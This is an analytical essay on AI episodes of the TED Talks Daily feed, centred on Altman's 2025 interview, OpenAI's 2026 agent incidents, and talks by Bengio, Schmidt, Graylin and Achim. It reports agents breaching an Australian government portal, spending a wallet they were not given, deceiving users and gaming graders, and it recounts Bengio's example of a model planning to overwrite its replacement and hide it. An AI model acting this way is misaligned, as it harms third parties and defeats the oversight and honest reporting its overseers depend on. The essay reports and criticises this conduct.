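Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had become Altman's rival, had accused him of being corrupted by the Ring of Power from *The Lord of the Rings*. Anderson raised this, and Altman asked for an example. Anderson cited OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure, but immediately said he didn't think money was Altman's motive. He was more worried that competition was forcing faster development. He then asked what having so much power felt like, without making Altman defend the change of structure, and Altman said it felt "shockingly the same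 as before".

There were better examples for a discussion of accountability. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The company had also used departing employees' equity to pressure them into promising not to criticise it. A board that can dismiss the chief executive and staff who can speak freely are two of the main ways to hold a company's leader responsible.

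Altman came closer to an answer that September, when he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in an interview, "The person you should hold accountable is me" (Fortune, 2025). But he was talking about the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, which he and the board ultimately decide. He offered to take the blame but didn't describe how anyone could overrule him.

Near the end, Anderson asked whether Altman would press a button that would probably give his baby son an unbelievable life but carried a 10% chance of destroying him. Altman said no, and that he didn't feel he was doing this with his work. Anderson then changed the subject without asking the obvious next question, what Altman thought the real odds were. Anderson's figure was not far-fetched, since many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk at least that high.

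Anderson asked whether AI companies could agree to slow down, and whether Altman would attend a small summit of ethicists and technologists to settle common safety limits. Altman said that companies already delay products that aren't ready, and that he was much more interested in what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users wanted than in "small elite summits". Asking users makes sense for his example, how much violence or stereotyping an image tool should allow, but less sense for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a technical question that most users can't answer.

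### Anderson as interviewer and host

Unlike most of the feed's talks, the interview included a second person who could object. In a talk of his own, Altman would probably not have raised the question about safety staff or admitted that he had abandoned his licensing proposal. However, TED can check a talk's script in advance but not live answers, so Anderson had to catch weak answers as they came, while covering more than a dozen subjects in 47 minutes.

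Anderson was also the host of the event and had invited Altman to it. He ended the interview by telling Altman that everyone there would be "cheering you on to do the right thing". Altman seems to have understood how useful this was to him. Three times he answered a question about himself by asking for Anderson's opinion, and each time Anderson politely gave it, though a reporter who wasn't also the host might have waited for Altman's answer.

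VentureBeat called the interview "sometimes tense" and credited Altman with engaging with difficult questions, but noted a lack of concrete answers on safeguards. In *Chris Anderson interviews Sam Altman at TED 2025*, a blogger who admires Altman also found him "pretty hermetic" and often annoyed, and noticed that he switched from discussing his own values to discussing OpenAI's goals. The blogger still thought the interview well worth watching and agreed with Altman that nobody can stop AI now, just as nobody can undo a discovery in physics. Some critics of OpenAI were impressed by the question about the button but thought Anderson had not pressed Altman hard enough about the Ring of Power.

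NPR's TED Radio Hour later broadcast part of the recording as *What OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks of AI disaster scenarios*. The introduction presented it as Altman's explanation of why "the rewards outweigh the risks", which is a fair summary of his view but leaves out how often Anderson challenged it.

Anderson had interviewed Altman before, for *The race to build AI that benefits humanity with Sam Altman* (2021), an episode from another TED podcast's season on optimism. TED's description raised the possibility that AI might "destroy humanity as we know it", but it presented OpenAI as leading the way to a better future "with an unusual new business model". In the 2025 interview, when Altman asked what he had done wrong, Anderson mentioned that business model first. Between the two interviews, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and reached a valuation of $300 billion.

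### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

Altman's claim that a good agent has to be a safe one can now be compared with OpenAI's disclosures. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models went ahead after writing down doubts about whether they should.

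The best-documented case is the breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

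OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September at an address for public tip-offs, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

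None of this quite refutes Altman, who was talking about customers. They will stop using an agent that harms them. But neither the Australian government nor the wallet's owner was the customer here. The agents were in training or testing, and customers could hardly have punished OpenAI for incidents it had not yet noticed. The commercial incentive Altman described is real, but it gives much less protection to everyone else whose systems an agent can reach.

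The disclosures do more to weaken Altman's argument about learning from feedback while the stakes are low. The stakes were fairly low, and OpenAI did learn from the incidents, but the feedback took months to arrive. Anderson had asked whether the company could shut things down quickly if it saw a danger, but in the Medicare case OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice that anything had happened.

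The 19 cases also don't show the full extent of the problem. OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned agent activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It had also kept quiet about its agents' hijacking of a German wiki forum until Reuters reported it (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, lists 44 cases so far in which an agent clearly acted against its own user's intention, and 25 of them involved deception as well as overreach.

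OpenAI says it has since tightened security, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such work. It has also improved the grading of its models' behaviour, because automated graders sometimes reward cheating they fail to detect. In the hospital data case, the grader marked some of the agent's answers correct. The most recent of the 19 cases, from 6 October, involved a grader that itself tried to upload fraudulent reports.

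OpenAI apologised for the breach and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It promised money for the country's cyber defences and a local task force. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October to answer for the incident.

Despite the incidents, OpenAI had released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, by mid-October. In early September, with the release due any day, Altman had told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". OpenAI may well have fixed enough before the release to justify it, but outsiders have to rely largely on the company's word for that.

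On stage in Vancouver, Altman suggested that AI companies might put together the right framework themselves. But in November, Australia's government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly.

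## The other AI talks in the feed

Yudkowsky's warning and Altman's interview are unusual for TED Talks Daily. Most of its AI episodes are about work, schools, art or relationships, and very few are about whether people can keep AI under control.

### How many episodes are about AI

For a rough count, an AI episode is one described as being about AI, and a safety episode is one about loss of control, catastrophic misuse or AI governance.

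In December 2025, the web page for *What 2025 Taught Us*, TED Talks Daily's end-of-year special, listed eight earlier episodes. Four were about AI, though none of them was about AI safety. Priya Lakhani talked about AI in classrooms, Amen Ra Mashariki about AI and the climate, Adam Aleksic about how chatbots influence people's choice of words, and Vlad Tenev about what happens when most of today's jobs disappear. The other four episodes were about friendship, a film that changes at every showing, win-lose thinking in business, and impostor syndrome.

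Half is far above the usual share, as longer lists show.

| Period | Episodes | About AI | Borderline | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 December 2025 to 13 February 2026 | 50 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 14 February to 4 April 2026 | 50 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 April to 4 June 2026 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| June 2026 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| July 2026 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 September to 16 October 2026 | 30 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
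| Total | 205 | 25 | 8 | 1 |

The four longer lists are the best guide to how common AI talks are in the feed. They cover 180 episodes, of which 20 (11%) are about AI. The share rises to 15% with borderline cases, such as an episode on Waymo's driverless cars and one with the novelist Margaret Atwood on what AI can't replace.

These figures are rough. The lists leave out most of the summer and everything after mid-October. One themed week can take up much of a short list, as five of the nine June episodes were old talks about love, and half of the July ones came from a series on health and technology. The descriptions are publicity, and may not mention safety even if the speaker discusses it at length. The totals also include re-releases and the Sunday episodes from other podcasts, so AI's share of new talks is higher.

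Only Alvin Graylin's episode, from January 2026, is clearly about AI safety. Two others might also count under a broader definition. In a February episode, the policy researcher Nanjira Sambuli proposed an ethical compass for AI. In *Why humans should merge with AI*, the entrepreneur Phoenix argues from evolutionary biology that people should "eat the AI" by merging with it.

Safety had been more prominent a year earlier. Between 15 April and 20 May 2025, the feed featured Altman, Tristan Harris, Eric Schmidt and Yoshua Bengio, who all discussed AI's dangers. In *Why AI is our ultimate test and greatest invitation*, Harris (2025) argued that reckless deployment of AI is a choice and not inevitable. He had warned TED about social media eight years before. In *The Narrow Path*, an edited text of the 2025 talk, Harris (2025) says that people failed to face social media's downsides in time.

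The same weeks of 2026 also followed a main TED conference, but the AI episodes were different. In TED's list for that spring, Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, offers a plan for workers who lose out to AI, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth explains why AI is unlikely to become conscious. Peter Steinberger describes letting his AI agent OpenClaw loose on the internet and says, "The lobster is loose, and it's not going back into the tank." Two months after that episode, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

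### Who the speakers are

The 25 AI episodes have 25 speakers, not counting the hosts. Ten are founders, executives or technologists, including the head of education at OpenAI. Six are researchers, and four are consultants or advisers. The remaining five are two artists, a psychotherapist, Raimondo, and Aleksic, who writes about language and comes closest to being a professional critic.

Some of the 25 people fit more than one category. Llion Jones, counted as a researcher, helped invent the transformer and later cofounded an AI company. None of the 25 is a journalist who reports on the AI companies, and TED's descriptions don't present any of them as a specialist in AI safety. Founders and executives have reasons not to dwell on the risks of their own products.

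### Yoshua Bengio on AI agents

Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI. He spoke at TED2025 on 8 April, and the feed carried his 15-minute talk, *The catastrophic risks of AI* (Bengio, 2025), on 20 May.

Bengio worried less about what AI systems know than about how well they can plan and act for themselves. He cited a study that found the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled every seven months. He also described an experiment in which a model read that a new version would replace it. In its written reasoning, the model planned to overwrite the new version with its own code and weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It also tried to deceive people about this. Companies still have strong commercial reasons to build more capable agents, and Bengio complained that a sandwich is more heavily regulated than AI.

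The incidents of 2026, when agents broke rules during work that people had assigned them, make it much harder to dismiss such experiments on the grounds that researchers designed them to tempt the model. However, the incidents support Bengio's warning about deception better than his warning about self-preservation. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and altered their answers to hide it. They were apparently trying to score well, not to stay alive, but an agent that evades its monitors for that reason is still dangerous.

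Bengio's proposed remedy is "Scientist AI", a system that predicts what is true and has no goals of its own. Today's chatbots learn largely by imitating what people write, so their answers may reflect what a person would say rather than what the evidence supports. Bengio wants to train a model to distinguish between the two. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a later research talk, he argues that such a system might withhold something it knows but wouldn't lie, and that people could trust it when it expresses high confidence.

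The predictor's first use would be as a guardrail. Before an ordinary agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The design is attractive because the predictor would have no incentive to understate the risk of the agent's actions. It would still have to predict the consequences correctly, which is hard when an action is one harmless-looking step in a long plan.

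Another difficulty is that a good predictor is most of what an agent needs. Anyone could ask it which action would best achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and repeat. Bengio knows this, and in his interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin he envisages using Scientist AI as an agent in the longer term. He also argues that predictors with hidden goals make up a tiny fraction of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to emerge by accident. But training favours some kinds of predictor over others, so their rarity may not make them unlikely to emerge, and nobody has yet built a Scientist AI at full scale. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build one, had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, while a model to compete with the leading ones would cost billions.

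Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, replied to Bengio from the same stage three days later. His interviewer, Bilawal Sidhu, said that Bengio wanted AI labs to stop developing autonomous agents. Schmidt called the concerns legitimate but said that "stopping things in a globally competitive market doesn't really work", and that the world needed guardrails instead. This is a serious objection to a halt by one company or country, but a weak one to Scientist AI, which is a guardrail. Schmidt even listed cases in which people should unplug a system, such as when agents invent a language people can't follow or a model copies itself without permission, but neither he nor Bengio explained how to make every competitor unplug such a system.

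Bengio has since become more alarmed. In September 2026 he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed safeguards like those on nuclear arms (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). On 8 October he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. He admitted that he had once played down the dangers because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and urged safety-minded staff to leave the companies building the most advanced models.

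That advice is hard to reconcile with his own plan. A company has to choose to put a guardrail on its agents, and the employees most likely to argue for one are the ones Bengio wants to quit. OpenAI's own security team found the Medicare breach. Leaving makes more sense for people who have tried and failed to change a company's decisions, or who could build the alternative elsewhere. LawZero, at least, has room for some of them, since it was preparing to expand to Berlin in November, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026).

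### Eric Schmidt on hype and electricity

The feed released Schmidt's interview, *The AI revolution is underhyped* (Schmidt, 2025), five days before Bengio's talk. Schmidt thought most people still judged AI by ChatGPT's ability to write and had missed the newer models that could plan, checking and revising their work as they went. He expected agents to eventually run all business processes, and called the arrival of superintelligence the most important event in at least 500 years.

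In TED's transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI and Future*, Schmidt was less sure about scientific discovery. He said that a great scientist may notice a pattern in one field and apply it in another, and that "today, our systems cannot do that". AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so he too may have underestimated it.

His economic claims are weaker. He cited a study that predicted productivity growth of about 30% a year, though he admitted that it made a lot of assumptions. At that rate, output per worker would rise nearly fourteenfold in a decade. Kapoor and colleagues' point about bottlenecks, that organisations change more slowly than AI does, is a strong reply.

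Schmidt described one bottleneck, electricity. He said that America needed another 90 gigawatts of power for AI, equal to 90 nuclear power stations, and was building none. That week he had complained to Congress that new transmission lines take an average of 18 years, according to R&D World. At TED he suggested using Canada's hydroelectric power, though he acknowledged that President Trump's tariffs made this awkward (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). That July he said on a podcast that "AI's natural limit is electricity, not chips", and raised the figure to 92 gigawatts (Fortune, 2025). He was still discussing the 92 gigawatts on Moonshots (2026) the following March.

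Schmidt's figure of 90 gigawatts looks high next to the International Energy Agency's projection from November 2026. The agency expects the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is an increase of about 515 terawatt-hours from 2025, when they used about 485, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. Ninety gigawatts running all year would come to nearly 790 terawatt-hours in the United States alone. Even at two-thirds of full power, the extra American demand in Schmidt's figure would match the growth the agency expects worldwide.

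Schmidt gave no date for his 90 gigawatts, so he may have meant a later date. The agency also agrees with him that power is holding AI back, and it blames slow grid connections and shortages of electrical equipment. But it lists shortages of memory and chip packaging too, so Schmidt was wrong to say "not chips". He also made the problem sound more hopeless than it is by measuring the demand in nuclear power stations, because data centres can run on gas, wind, solar or hydroelectric power.

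Several later speakers in the feed offered answers. Philip Johnston wanted to put data centres in space. In TED's February list, the computer scientist Ayşe Coskun proposed using data centres as virtual batteries to steady the grid. In September the climate expert Ari Matusiak suggested in TED's feed that technology companies pay to make people's homes more efficient and use the power this saves.

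Schmidt argued that a race between two countries towards superintelligence could lead to war. If one country is six months ahead and AI speeds up its own improvement, the lead will grow until the other can never catch up. The country behind will then be tempted to steal the leader's code, sabotage its model or, as a last resort, bomb its data centre. Yudkowsky would accept such a bombing to enforce a ban on AI training, but Schmidt feared that a country would do it to win the race. He thought the world had about five years to prepare. His argument depends on a small lead becoming permanent and the country behind realising this in time to act.

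### Alvin Graylin on sharing AI

Graylin thinks the race itself is the mistake. He was born in China, moved to the United States as a child and has worked in technology in both countries. He gave his ten-minute talk, in conversation with the journalist Manoush Zomorodi, at TEDNext 2025, another of TED's own conferences. The feed carried it on 20 January 2026.

*3 possible futures for AI* (Graylin and Zomorodi, 2025) describes a future in which technology giants create a class of trillionaires, one in which competition ends in war, and one in which humanity builds AI together and shares it. Graylin names them after the films *Elysium* and *Mad Max* and the series *Star Trek*. He considers extreme inequality the most likely under present policies. To reach the shared future, he wants a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together and whose results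 they share.

He makes the case more fully in TED Radio Hour's *Who is really shaping the future of AI?* (2025). He argues that American companies talk up a contest with China because it wins them contracts and lighter regulation, while they are mostly competing with one another. He cites China's plan to use AI in medicine, farming and schools, and the models its companies release for anyone to use, as evidence that the country is not simply trying to dominate. He also recalls asking influential people in Washington what would happen if America used AI to hold China back. They expected China to fight, and one said war was inevitable.

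Zomorodi asked why anyone should trust China's offer to share when it watches its citizens and tightly controls what they can say. The NPR correspondent John Ruwitch added that open models also win China influence abroad. Graylin can accept both points, because a free model is useful whatever the motive of the company that released it. But he needs more than free models, because a joint project would require each government to believe that the other wasn't hiding a better system. He doesn't explain how they could check.

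CERN's findings are also easy to share because no country loses much if a rival learns the mass of a particle, whereas advanced AI has immediate military and commercial value. Sharing the most powerful models with everyone would also give them to people who want to misuse them, as Schmidt had warned about open models. Graylin's three futures leave out less dramatic possibilities, such as two wary countries that keep competing but agree on a few rules.

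Something like that now has more support. In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). A regulator is easier to agree on than a shared laboratory because countries and companies could keep their own projects, but the United States and China would still have to let outsiders inspect their projects.

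### Tudor Achim on proof

Achim is a computer scientist who founded Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, with Tenev. In Achim, in *The path to mathematical superintelligence*, a 2026 episode, he addresses AI's habit of stating falsehoods with confidence. He wants to ground it in formal verification, and traces the idea to the philosopher Leibniz, who dreamed of a logical language in which errors would be impossible. (TED's description calls the idea 400 years old, though Leibniz was born in 1646.)

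Formal verification translates a claim and its proof into a language so exact that a computer can check every step. The checker is a fairly small program that applies fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. People can therefore rely on the checker instead of having to trust the AI that wrote the proof. The AI can also make thousands of bad guesses with little harm, and it can learn from the checker's results without waiting for a person to mark its work.

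Mathematical results in 2026 have largely borne out Achim's optimism. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post from early December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Machine checking was part of this, but often as the last step. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). At Google DeepMind, a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano worked out a proof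 of a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, and DeepMind then used computers to check the main theorems (Radar Digital, 2026, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*). So AI doesn't seem to need formal proof to find results, though formal proof is an excellent way to confirm them.

Achim also hopes the method will make AI a rigorous partner for science in general, but that is harder to support. A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true or that the formal statement means what its author intended. A checked proof about a drug's effect on a simplified model of a cell might still be wrong about patients. The method should do better with software, where engineers can often state exactly what a program must do.

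Some mathematicians have a different objection. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that the purpose of solving them is understanding. A computer can certify a proof that no person has understood, but they thought much of the work would then remain.
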